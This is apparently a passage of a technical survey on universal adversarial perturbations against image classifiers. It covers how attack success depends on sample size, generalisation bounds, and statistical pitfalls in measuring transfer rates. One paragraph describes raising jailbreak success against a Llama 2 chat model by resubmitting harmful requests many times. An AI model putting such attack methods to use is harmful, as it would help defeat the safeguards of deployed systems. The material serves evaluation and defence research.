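Most recent methods look for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the average loss of a fixed model $h$ on the $n$ images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(h(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The label $y_i$ is usually the model's own prediction for the unaltered image, so the attacker doesn't need correct labels. The simplest method, SPGD, applies PGD to one shared perturbation $\delta$. It adds $\delta$ to a small batch of images, averages the gradients of their losses and takes a single PGD step. The attacker freezes $\delta$ after a fixed number of passes through the $n$ images.

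The fitted rate is the fooling rate (the share of changed labels) on the $n$ images, and the held-out rate is the fooling rate on images not used in the fitting. With a single fixed model, the target class has one member, so there is no need to take a minimum over targets. If the loss is 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, the fitted rate minus the held-out rate therefore estimates the attack generalisation error. Testing the frozen perturbation on a different model gives a transfer rate, which also includes the effect of changing the model.

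### Fitted and held-out success compared

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, reported both fitted and held-out error rates. They trained a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation, and compared it with the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and with an attack that uses no images. The image-free attack adjusts random noise until it produces excessively large activations in the network's layers. The table gives both rates for a max-norm budget of 10/255.

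| Network | Generator (%) | Original algorithm (%) | Attack without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 64.9 / 66.6 | 59.9 / 57.2 | 21.9 / 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 83.2 / 85.1 | 76.3 / 76.0 | 37.4 / 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 75.3 / 75.0 | 68.4 / 67.9 | 35.6 / 34.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 84.9 / 84.6 | 83.6 / 82.3 | 40.7 / 41.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 88.9 / 88.1 | 88.8 / 87.9 | 37.0 / 36.9 |
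| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 77.3 / 77.1 | 75.0 / 73.8 | 33.6 / 33.7 |

They also tested Euclidean budgets. Across all 24 comparisons for the two attacks that learn from images, the fitted rate minus the held-out rate ranged from $-1.9$ to $2.9$ points and averaged about half a point.

Even these small differences may not come from overfitting. The attack without images can't overfit the training images, yet on CIFAR-10 its error rate was 0.9 to 1.8 points higher on them than on the validation images. On ImageNet the two rates were within 0.4 points of each other. One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 networks had been trained on the same images that the attacks were fitted to. For ImageNet, Hayes and Danezis split the official validation set into 40,000 images for fitting and 10,000 for scoring, and classifiers aren't normally trained on any of these images. The ImageNet rows therefore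 give a cleaner measurement of overfitting, with a gap of 0.2 to 1.3 points for the two fitted attacks.

These attacks were learned from 40,000 or 50,000 images, so a small gap isn't surprising. A harder test is whether the gap stays small when the attacker has far fewer images.

### How success grows with the number of images

Hayes and Danezis also trained their generator on subsets of CIFAR-10. It fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of the validation images when trained on 50 images, five from each category, and on 80.2% when trained on 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set.

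Later attacks did much better with small samples. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced DUAttack, which builds a perturbation out of diagonal stripes. At each step, it tries adding and subtracting a stripe pattern and keeps whichever version changes more labels. DUAttack gets those labels by querying the attacked model, so it isn't a pure transfer attack.

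In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) combined added noise with a slight warp, using the same noise and warp for every image.

In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023), Liu, Zhong and colleagues addressed a weakness of SPGD, which uses only the sign of each batch's gradient. If one batch gives a coordinate a gradient of 0.70 and the next gives it $-0.01$, SPGD takes a full step up and then a full step down, and the strong signal is lost. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), adds up the gradients from many small batches before it takes the sign. In this example the sum is 0.69, so SGA takes a step up.

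The next table shows how held-out success on the attacked model changed with the number of images.

| Attack | Model and budget | Images scored | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 10,000 | 17.1% from 50 images, 80.2% from 10,000, 85.1% from 50,000 |
| Wu, Zhou and colleagues | VGG-16 on ImageNet, Euclidean length about 4,000 | 10,000 | Over 50% from 32, 77.4% from 500 |
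| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | GoogLeNet on ImageNet, noise of 0.03 plus warping | 50,000 | Over 60% from 500, about 80% from 1,000, 94.4% from 10,000 |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | VGG-16 on ImageNet, 10/255 | 50,000 | 89.8% from 500, 98.0% from 10,000 |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | ResNet-152 on ImageNet, 10/255 | 50,000 | 52.1% from 500, 93.2% from 10,000 |

The budget for DUAttack is a length of 4,000, measured on pixel values from 0 to 255. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 10, which is similar to the other ImageNet budgets. The noise limit of 0.03 is on a scale from 0 to 1 and corresponds to about 8/255.

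Liu, Zhong and colleagues say that 500 images came close to the result from 10,000 on AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. This is a fair description of those three networks, where the rate was 3 to 9 points lower with 500 images. The rate fell from 90.6% to 68.3% on GoogLeNet and by 41 points on ResNet-152.

In contrast, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* that sample size hardly mattered, even with as few as 100 images. They tested a directly optimised perturbation and a generator, both with a budget of 10/255, in attacks that accept any wrong label and attacks that aim for the label "grey owl". All the attacks were on one network, ResNet-50, with full access to it.

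### Learning from 500 images with newer methods

More recent work has removed most of the disadvantage of a small sample. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents DM-UAP, a method that deliberately makes the fitting problem harder. For each batch, it first adjusts a copy of the model's weights, within a small radius, so that the model classifies the batch more confidently. It then adjusts the images, within their own small radius, to make them even easier to classify. Finally, it updates the perturbation, which now has to fool the adjusted model on the adjusted images. The two radii start small and grow with each pass.

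Zhang, Xu and colleagues fitted perturbations to five ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) with a budget of 10/255, and tested the perturbations on 50,000 validation images. The table shows averages of their results. "Own model" is the network the perturbation was fitted to, and "other models" are the remaining four.

| Method | Own model, 500 images (%) | Own model, 10,000 (%) | Other models, 500 (%) | Other models, 10,000 (%) |
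|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 27.1 | 69.4 | 19.8 | 39.8 |
| SPGD | 60.4 | 91.7 | 32.2 | 56.1 |
| SGA | 77.9 | 94.5 | 47.8 | 61.2 |
| AT-UAP | 86.6 | 94.7 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| DM-UAP | 92.3 | 95.9 | 59.4 | 64.3 |

AT-UAP is an earlier method that adjusts the images but not the model. With DM-UAP, using 20 times as many images raises success by less than 4 points on the fitted model and about 5 points on the others. The gap between models is much larger. At 500 images, success is 33 points lower on the other four networks than on the fitted one. An attacker who already has 500 images and wants better transfer would probably gain more from working on the substitute than from collecting more images.

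Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't report fitted rates, the fooling rates on the images an attack was learned from, and nor do the other studies since 2017 that compare sample sizes. Their held-out rates still limit how large the gap can be, because a fitted rate can't exceed 100%. DM-UAP, learned from 500 images, fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of the validation images, so its fitted rate was at most 3.2 points higher. The gap is at most 3.9 points for AlexNet, 11.9 for GoogLeNet and 16.1 for ResNet-152. The generator that learned from 50 images had a held-out rate of only 17.1%, so its gap could be as large as 82.9 points.

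### Why the studies disagree

A low held-out rate has two possible causes. The perturbation may have overfitted, with a high rate on the images it was learned from but a low rate on others. Or the method may never have found a strong perturbation, in which case the fitted rate is low too. Only the first is a generalisation error, and without the fitted rate we can't be sure which one happened.

The 50-image generator was probably poorly optimised. The attack without images fooled the same ResNet-101 on 36.5% of the validation images under the same budget, more than twice the generator's rate. Having 50 images can't provide less information than having none, so a better training procedure would have done better with them. Hayes and Danezis list 500 passes in batches of 128 as their CIFAR-10 settings. If they kept those settings for the subsets, the generator got 500 updates from 50 images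 and nearly 200,000 from the full training set. Their method also starts with a small perturbation and enlarges it when the training loss stops improving, so the short run may have ended below the full budget. They also write that the number of samples makes no significant difference, which is inconsistent with their figures.

The ImageNet comparisons have the same problem. Liu, Zhong and colleagues list 20 passes in batches of 250 for SPGD, which gives 800 updates with 10,000 images but only 40 with 500. On ResNet-152, SPGD's success rate fell from 90.8% with 10,000 images to 23.4% with 500. With 500 images, SGA's main loop also makes 40 updates, but each uses 100 small-batch gradients, and its success rate was 52.1%.

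An experiment with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, supports this explanation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fitted perturbations to AlexNet and VGG-16 together and averaged success over those two and four other networks. Adding momentum to SPGD raised the average from 37.2% to 54.3% with 500 images, but only from 67.3% to 69.1% with 10,000. Momentum adds no information about images, so ineffective optimisation probably caused much of what looked like a shortage of data. The number of updates can't fully explain the results, because DM-UAP appears to update its perturbation no more often than SPGD in these experiments and does far better, although it takes about five times as long to run on VGG-16.

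Weng, Luo and colleagues used a different optimiser and rescaled the perturbation to the full budget after every update. The perturbation is therefore at full strength from the first step, which helps when there are few steps. This may explain why they saw so little effect of sample size. They also used only one network, and the effect of sample size varies between networks. Going from 500 to 10,000 images raised DM-UAP's success rate against the network it was learned from by 1.1 points for AlexNet and 9.0 for ResNet-152.

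Repeated tests of the same method also give different results. With 500 training images, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on 57.1% of images in tests by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, but on 33.3% in tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. With 10,000 training images, the two results were 76.6% and 80.2%. The 24-point difference at 500 images is larger than many of the differences between methods, so single figures from small samples deserve some caution.

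### What a counting bound requires

How many images would an attacker need in order to prove in advance that the gap is small? The simplest argument counts the available perturbations. For a single perturbation chosen before seeing the images, Hoeffding's inequality says that the fitted rate exceeds the expected rate by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. If there are $M$ possible perturbations, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $M$ times as large. Setting that to $\omega$ and solving for $n$ gives

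$$n=\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\omega)}{2t^2}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255 and whole brightness steps, each value can change by any of 17 amounts, from $-8$ to $8$, so there are $M=17^{3072}$ possible perturbations and $\ln M\approx8{,}700$. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the attacker needs about 435,000 images, almost nine times the CIFAR-10 training set. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image and a budget of 10/255, the same calculation gives about 23 million images. DM-UAP's gap on VGG-16 was at most 0.032 with 500 images.

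This bound covers every method that outputs one of the $M$ perturbations, including a generator with a fixed random input. The bound doesn't depend on how many weights the generator has, since two generators that produce the same perturbation are the same attack. Counting the $M$ perturbations no longer works if the generator produces a different perturbation for each image.

The model must also be independent of the $n$ images. Both Liu, Zhong and colleagues and Zhang, Xu and colleagues fitted their perturbations to ImageNet training images, on which their networks had been trained. A proof for that case would also have to account for the images' influence on the model.

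### Tightening the bound

There are several ways to reduce the count:

| Restriction | $\ln M$ | Images needed for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, 17 levels per value | 8,704 | 435,000 |
| Every value at $+8$ or $-8$ | 2,129 | 107,000 |
| 1,000 choices between two options | 693 | 35,000 |
| One 8 by 8 tile, repeated | 544 | 27,000 |

The third row applies to DUAttack if it handles all the images as one batch. Its stripe positions are drawn at random, independently of the images, so the images can influence only whether each of the 1,000 steps adds or subtracts. The stripes also limit the final pattern to at most 672 free numbers instead of 150,528, because each colour channel is a combination of 224 shifted diagonals.

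Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) introduced tiling in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, where they attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They expected a full-size perturbation to overfit because it has as many adjustable values as the image, so they optimised a small patch and repeated it across the image. They report that limiting the perturbation's capacity in this way is important when the training set is small.

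The bound is also tighter when the perturbation fools all $n$ images it was learned from. If a perturbation fails on more than a share $t$ of new images, the probability that it fools all $n$ is below $e^{-tn}$, which is much smaller than $e^{-2nt^2}$ for small $t$. For the unrestricted CIFAR-10 perturbation, this reduces the number of images required from 435,000 to 87,000.

None of this brings the number of images close to 500. For 500 images to guarantee a gap of 0.1, the formula requires the attacker to choose among only about 1,100 perturbations, and no realistic restriction on pixel patterns leaves so few. Counting perturbations also gives the wrong result for the warping attack of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues. A warp adds two numbers per pixel, or about 100,000 for a 224 by 224 image, so it should need more data. In their experiments on GoogLeNet, warping with weaker noise did about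 as well from 1,000 images as noise alone did from 4,000.

Counting is weak because it treats every perturbation as a possible result of the sample, when different samples may lead to much the same pattern. Weng, Luo and colleagues found that perturbations learned from two different photograph collections looked very similar when they used the same loss. A bound based on mutual information can account for this similarity. As with the bound for substitute models, the average gap is at most $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$, where $I$ now measures how much the final perturbation depends on the particular images. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1 with $n=500$, $I$ must be at most 10 nats, or about 14 bits. Nobody has shown that $I$ is that low for a real attack, and similar appearance is weak evidence, since patterns that look alike can still differ in many small ways.

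Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, give more reasons to think these patterns are simple. They studied perturbations that push a ResNet-18 towards a chosen label. Much of the effect came from small regions that look like the chosen object, such as a bird's head. The perturbations also kept part of their effect when shifted, while perturbations made for a single image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

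They also varied the number of images each perturbation was learned from. They added the perturbations to images, relabelled each image with its perturbation's target label, and trained a new classifier on the result. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images shows how much useful information about the categories the perturbations contain. It was 74.5% for perturbations made for one image, 34.3% for 16 images, 21.8% for 32 and 19.1% for 256, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy fell only slightly beyond about 32 images, but the visible patterns kept developing and clearly resembled the target object only from about 64. Neither result measures how often the attacks succeed.

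A proof could use such properties if someone turned them into a precise limit, for example on the number of local patterns and positions that a perturbation can combine. The limit would have to be fixed before looking at the sample, or the proof would have to account for the limit's dependence on the sample.

### Images from another source

An attacker may not have images from the distribution on which the target will be used. Suppose they learn $\delta$ from $n$ images drawn from a source $\mathcal{Q}$ and use it on images from $\mathcal{D}$. Write $\hat R_{\mathcal Q}$ for the fitted rate, and $R_{\mathcal Q}$ and $R_{\mathcal D}$ for the expected rates under the two distributions. Then

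$$\hat R_{\mathcal Q}(\delta)-R_{\mathcal D}(\delta)=\underbrace{\big[\hat R_{\mathcal Q}(\delta)-R_{\mathcal Q}(\delta)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\big[R_{\mathcal Q}(\delta)-R_{\mathcal D}(\delta)\big]}_{\text{distribution shift}}.$$

Adding images from $\mathcal{Q}$ reduces the first term but not necessarily the second, which can be negative if models are easier to fool on the images in $\mathcal{D}$.

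Weng, Luo and colleagues compared attacks learned from 20,000 ImageNet images with attacks learned from 20,000 images from COCO, another large collection of everyday photographs. They tested all the attacks on the ImageNet validation set. In the table, own-model success is averaged over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and transfer is from ResNet-50 to four other convolutional networks. "Direct" means they optimised the perturbation itself instead of training a generator.

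| Loss and attack type | Own model, ImageNet (%) | Own model, COCO (%) | Transfer, ImageNet (%) | Transfer, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, direct | 96.1 | 95.6 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| Cosine, generator | 95.6 | 96.1 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Cross-entropy, direct | 94.2 | 93.3 | 59.9 | 56.0 |
| Cross-entropy, generator | 98.9 | 98.9 | 77.6 | 77.8 |
| Margin, direct | 88.3 | 77.5 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| Margin, generator | 97.9 | 96.7 | 76.0 | 71.6 |

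The cosine loss pushes the model's outputs for the altered image away from those for the original, and the margin loss pushes a wrong label's score above the original label's. Across all six losses they tried and both attack types, using COCO lowered results by 1.6 points on the attacked model, 4.2 points on transfer from ResNet-50 and 0.7 points on transfer from VGG-19. They conclude that an attacker doesn't need the original training data, which seems right for these two collections. The directly optimised margin attack is an exception, with drops of 11 and 13 points. A generator trained on COCO with the same loss dropped by only 1 and 4 points, so the cause can't simply be that COCO lacks the necessary information.

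These results don't separate the two terms of the equation, because that would require scoring the COCO attacks on unused COCO images as well. Sampling error is probably small for both sources at 20,000 images, which leaves distribution shift and differences in optimisation as the likely causes. ImageNet and COCO are quite similar, so medical scans or drawings would be a harder test.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues changed the task as well as the images. They learned a perturbation for VGG-16 from 500 photographs in PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection, and used it against YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO. YOLOv3 made mistakes on 35 of 64 altered photographs. They don't say how many it got wrong without the perturbation, so the size of the effect is unclear.

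In the ImageNet experiments by Hayes and Danezis, the attack that used no photographs had held-out rates of 34% to 41%, compared with 77% to 88% for the generator. Real images therefore help a lot, but which everyday photographs are used seems to matter much less.

The images used to learn an attack can come from the same distribution as the target's training data without overlapping with it. Hayes and Danezis's ImageNet results show that a universal attack can succeed when it is learned from images the target network was not trained on. But they computed the perturbation with full access to that network. A black-box attacker also needs a substitute network, whose training data may overlap with the target's even if the images used to fit the perturbation don't.

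All five networks in the transfer experiments of Zhang, Xu and colleagues were trained on the ImageNet training set, so the results don't show how well an attack transfers when the attacker lacks the target's training data. The experiments by Szegedy and colleagues and by Wang and Farnia gave conflicting results on how much access to that data matters. The split design could settle the question for universal perturbations. An experimenter would fit the perturbation to images from the half used to train the substitute, then compare its success on unseen images against one target trained on that half and another trained on the other half.

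## How precisely a test set measures transfer

Many of the comparisons so far depend on differences of a few percentage points between transfer rates. If the experimenter fixes the attack and the target before drawing the test images, 1,000 images measure the transfer rate to within about 3 points. Published comparisons are usually less certain, because researchers often choose the attack using the test images, and because success varies much more between targets than between samples of images.

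### One attack, one target, fresh images

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the attack fools the target on image $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With the attack and target fixed, the $X_i$ are independent, and each equals 1 with the same probability $p$, the true transfer rate. There is nothing to select, so the analysis needs no complexity term. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the measured rate $\hat p$, which is the average of $n$ of them, has standard error

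$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 images and a transfer rate of 0.30, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The measured rate is roughly normally distributed in a sample this large, so the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, each way.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. For any $s>0$, Markov's inequality applied to $e^{sn(\hat p-p)}$ gives

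$$\mathbb{P}(\hat p-p\ge t)\ \le\ e^{-snt}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X_i-p)}\big]\ \le\ e^{-snt+ns^2/8}.$$

The second step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which says that each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ when $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. Doubling this to cover errors in both directions, setting it equal to $\omega$ and solving for $t$ gives

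$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\omega)}{2n}}.$$

With $\omega=0.05$ and 1,000 images, the margin is ±4.3 points. It is wider partly because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at $p=0.5$. The bound also holds at every sample size and for any loss between 0 and 1, not only for error counts.

| Test images | 95% margin at a rate of 0.30 (points) | Hoeffding's margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
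| 100 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The normal interval is inaccurate when the success rate is near zero. Wang and colleagues tested SU, an attack that aims for a chosen wrong label, and it never succeeded in 1,000 attempts against four of their five defended targets. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, but a true rate of 0.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies such rare events in tests of language models, where small evaluations also give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

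The formulas also assume that the attacked images are independent, which is not true if many of them come from the same photograph. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 images and 100 altered versions of each. The standard deviation of transfer success was 0.45 over all 10,000 versions but averaged 0.19 among versions of the same image. Taken at face value, these figures imply a standard error of about 4.1 points for the average, compared with 0.45 points for 10,000 independent examples. The 10,000 versions estimate the average about as precisely as 120 independent ones would.

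### Choosing the attack on the test images

Suppose a researcher tests 20 methods on 1,000 images each, with independent errors, and reports the best result. Every method has a true transfer rate of 0.30. The highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best method's measured rate is on average about 2.7 percentage points above its true rate. With 100 methods, the average excess is 3.6 points.

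Methods scored on the same images usually have correlated errors, which make the bias smaller, as with the minimum over targets. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the best score among 20 methods is about 1.9 points too high.

Tuning an attack's settings on the test images has the same effect, because each setting counts as another method. Leaving the settings untuned avoids this bias but limits the comparison to the settings used. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of real vision services, warns that its conclusions about attack algorithms have this limit. For example, it fixed one parameter of the CW attack at zero for comparability, although a larger value might suit an attacker better.

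Early stopping on part of the test set is usually a smaller problem. If Wang and Farnia's transfer rates include the 30% of test images they reserved for validation, they could be slightly too high. As a rough worst case for CIFAR-10, suppose an experimenter had 100 networks, all with a true transfer rate of 0.15, and picked the one that transferred best on the 3,000 reserved images. Its measured rate would be about 1.6 percentage points too high on those images and 0.5 points too high on all 10,000. Wang and Farnia selected by the substitute's performance instead, and the improvements they report on CIFAR-10 are mostly around 5 points.

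The standard remedy is a separate validation set. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues tuned each method on 500 images and tested it on 5,000 others. They also split the target models, tuning on one group and then testing on 15 more. Without those extra targets, an attack could overfit to the benchmark's models even if its test images were new.

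Comparing two attacks on the same images can also make the comparison more precise. Let $b$ be the number of images that only attack A fools the target on, and $c$ the number that only attack B does. The difference in transfer rates is $(b-c)/n$, and its estimated standard error is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A succeeds on 33% of 1,000 images and B on 30%. If each attack were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the 95% margin on the 3-point difference would be about ±4.1 points, so either attack could be the better one. If both are tested on the same images, and only A succeeds on $b=60$ of them and only B on $c=30$, the margin falls to ±1.9 points and A is clearly ahead on this target. With $b=200$ and $c=170$, the margin is ±3.8 points, because the attacks succeed on largely different images and pairing removes little of the noise.

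Testing many methods requires a further correction. If none of 20 new methods beats a baseline, and the researcher tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which widens the normal margin from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. The same correction in Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±5.8 points that holds for all 20 rates at once, including the best method's. The counting argument for universal perturbations uses the same reasoning for a vastly larger number of attacks. The correction requires the researcher to fix the list of methods before seeing any results.

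### Which images count

A larger or cleaner sample doesn't help if two studies measure different quantities. One common rule counts every image the target mislabels under attack, which measures $\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)\ne y)$. Another counts only images that the target labels correctly without an attack, which measures

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)\ne y\ \big|\ f(x)=y\big).$$

The table shows how much the rule can matter for one attack and one target. Suppose the target mislabels 10% of images with or without the attack. Without the attack, it labels the rest correctly, two-thirds of them confidently. The attack fools the target on 15% of the confidently labelled images and on 60% of the remaining third. It fools the substitute on 60% of the images that the target labels correctly without the attack, including every one on which it fools the target.

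| Images counted | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All images | 37 |
| Those the target labels correctly | 30 |
| Those the target labels correctly and confidently | 15 |
| Those the target labels correctly and the attack fools the substitute on | 50 |

Published work uses all of these rules or close variants of them. Wang and colleagues use no filter. Their adversarially trained target made errors on 40% to 50% of images under every gradient-based attack they tested, while ViT's error rate ranged from 7.5% to 68.4%. The adversarially trained model would probably make many of its errors without any attack. Wang and Farnia count only images that the target labels correctly, and Li and colleagues use only images that all ten of their main models label correctly. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) is stricter still and uses 496 images that all five classifiers labelled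 correctly with a confidence of about 0.98 or more.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) start with 5,000 images that all their source models label correctly, but calculate each attack's transfer rate only over the images on which it fools the substitute, so the denominator varies by attack. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute and VGG-16 as the target, the IR attack scored 66.3% and MI-FGSM, the iterated attack with momentum, scored 62.0%. But IR had fooled the ResNet-50 on only 92.8% of images, compared with nearly 100% for MI-FGSM. IR is no longer ahead when the rate is taken over all 5,000 images, since it fooled both networks on 61.6% of them and MI-FGSM did so on 61.9%.

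*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity. The researcher has to define that quantity by stating what counts as success, which distribution the attacker's goals come from, and what the attacker knows and can do. Comparing two success rates is meaningful if the population quantities are comparable and the measured rates are valid estimates of them. For a transfer attack, the definition has to specify the images, the filter, the perturbation budget and the population of targets.

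Chouldechova and colleagues use examples from jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with a harmful request. One earlier paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on a Llama 2 chat model just by submitting each unmodified request 50 times.

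Transfer attacks with random starting points offer the same opportunity. If each version of an image succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of five versions will succeed 83% of the time. The gain would probably be much smaller in practice, because versions of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 versions of each image.

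*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* objects that this analysis is qualitative and doesn't identify which gaps in the evidence more data would close. The filtering example partly answers this objection. Adding images makes the estimate of each of its four rates more precise but doesn't remove the differences between the rates.

### Variation across targets

A claim that an attack transfers well in general also depends on the sample of targets. Suppose an experimenter tests $n$ images on $m$ targets drawn independently from a population of models. The variance of the average success rate is

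$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}.$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the targets' true transfer rates, and $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between images, some of which are easy to attack on every target. The last term covers variation specific to each pair of image and target. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, ten targets give a standard error of at least $15/\sqrt{10}\approx4.7$ points, however many images the experimenter uses.

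The table assumes an average rate of 0.30 and divides the remaining variance equally between $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$.

| Targets | Images | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

With ten targets, increasing the test set from 1,000 to 50,000 images makes the average barely more precise. Using forty targets with 100 images each gives a more precise average than using ten targets with 50,000 each, and requires far fewer tests.

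A standard deviation of 15 points is realistic. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI-FGSM's success rates on seven undefended targets ranged from 14.5% to 57.9%, with a mean of 34.3% and a standard deviation of 16 points. The standard error of the mean is 6.1 points. The 95% interval is about ±15 points, using the $t$ distribution because the standard deviation is estimated from only seven targets.

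Even this interval assumes that the seven targets resemble a random draw from the models of interest, but benchmark designers don't choose models at random. The three convolutional networks averaged 49.6% and the four transformers 22.8%, so a different mix would give a different average. Separate averages for the two types are more informative. The worst-case score avoids averaging over targets, but has its own bias.

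Another problem with the overall averages in the same benchmark is that they include the substitute, which a measure of transfer should leave out. A later iterated attack, VA-I-FGSM, beats the one-step attack by 32.3% to 30.3% on those averages, but the one-step attack leads by 28.7% to 26.7% once the substitute is excluded.

### Resampling images and targets together

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and it can account for variation across both images and targets. The experimenter starts with a table of successes and failures, with one row per image and one column per target. They draw $n$ rows and $m$ columns with replacement, average the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

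With only ten targets, this interval tends to be somewhat too narrow, because ten models represent the population poorly. The problem is worse when the models are related. If five of the ten are ResNets, an attack may tend to succeed or fail on all five together, so the experimenter should resample whole families instead of single models.

To compare two attacks, the experimenter uses the same rows and columns for both and records the difference each time. Variation in how hard the targets are to fool then mostly cancels. Wang and colleagues also tested VMI-FGSM, which adds a correction to MI-FGSM based on gradients at nearby points. On the same seven targets, it beat MI-FGSM by 12.9 to 28.3 points, with an average of 20.3. The standard error of that average difference over targets is 2.3 points, compared with 6.1 points for MI-FGSM's own average.

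### Reading a published error bar

Wang and Farnia attach a ± figure to each transfer rate, but the main paper doesn't define it. It could be a standard deviation over training runs, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. Their main CIFAR-10 results with spectral normalisation support similar conclusions whichever it is.

The transfer rate for AlexNet, PGD and VGG-16 without regularisation is 0.105 ± 0.011. With 10,000 test images, the binomial standard error is 0.003 and the 95% margin is 0.006. Across all 24 transfer rates in that set of results, the ± figure is 2 to 12 times the binomial standard error, with a median of about 3.5. Even if the ± figures are 95% margins, they are usually well above the binomial margin, and about equal to it in the closest case. Excluding images that the target mislabels raises the binomial error only slightly. The remaining error most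 likely comes from variation between training runs. If so, repeating the training would improve these estimates more than adding test images.

If the runs all used the same test images, the spread between runs would leave out most of the error from the choice of images, and that error would have to be added separately. The spread would also leave out variation between target architectures, because each rate is for one architecture.

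The rise from 0.105 to 0.162 with spectral normalisation is large compared with the ± figures of 0.011 and 0.012. Some other comparisons are much less clear, such as Inception on CIFAR-100 with PGD, where the rate rose from 0.303 to 0.330, each ± 0.017. If those ± figures are standard deviations of single runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.024, almost as large as the rise of 0.027. The evidence for regularisation comes more from the agreement across datasets, substitutes and attacks than from any one comparison like this.

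### Re-running attacks under common conditions

Several research groups have tested published attacks again under one set of conditions. The three largest benchmarks here all use ImageNet-style images.

| Benchmark | Test images | Models attacked | Max-norm budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 5,000 | 18, of four types | 16/255 |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 10, then 15 more | 8/255 |
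| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 13, including 5 defended models | 16/255 |

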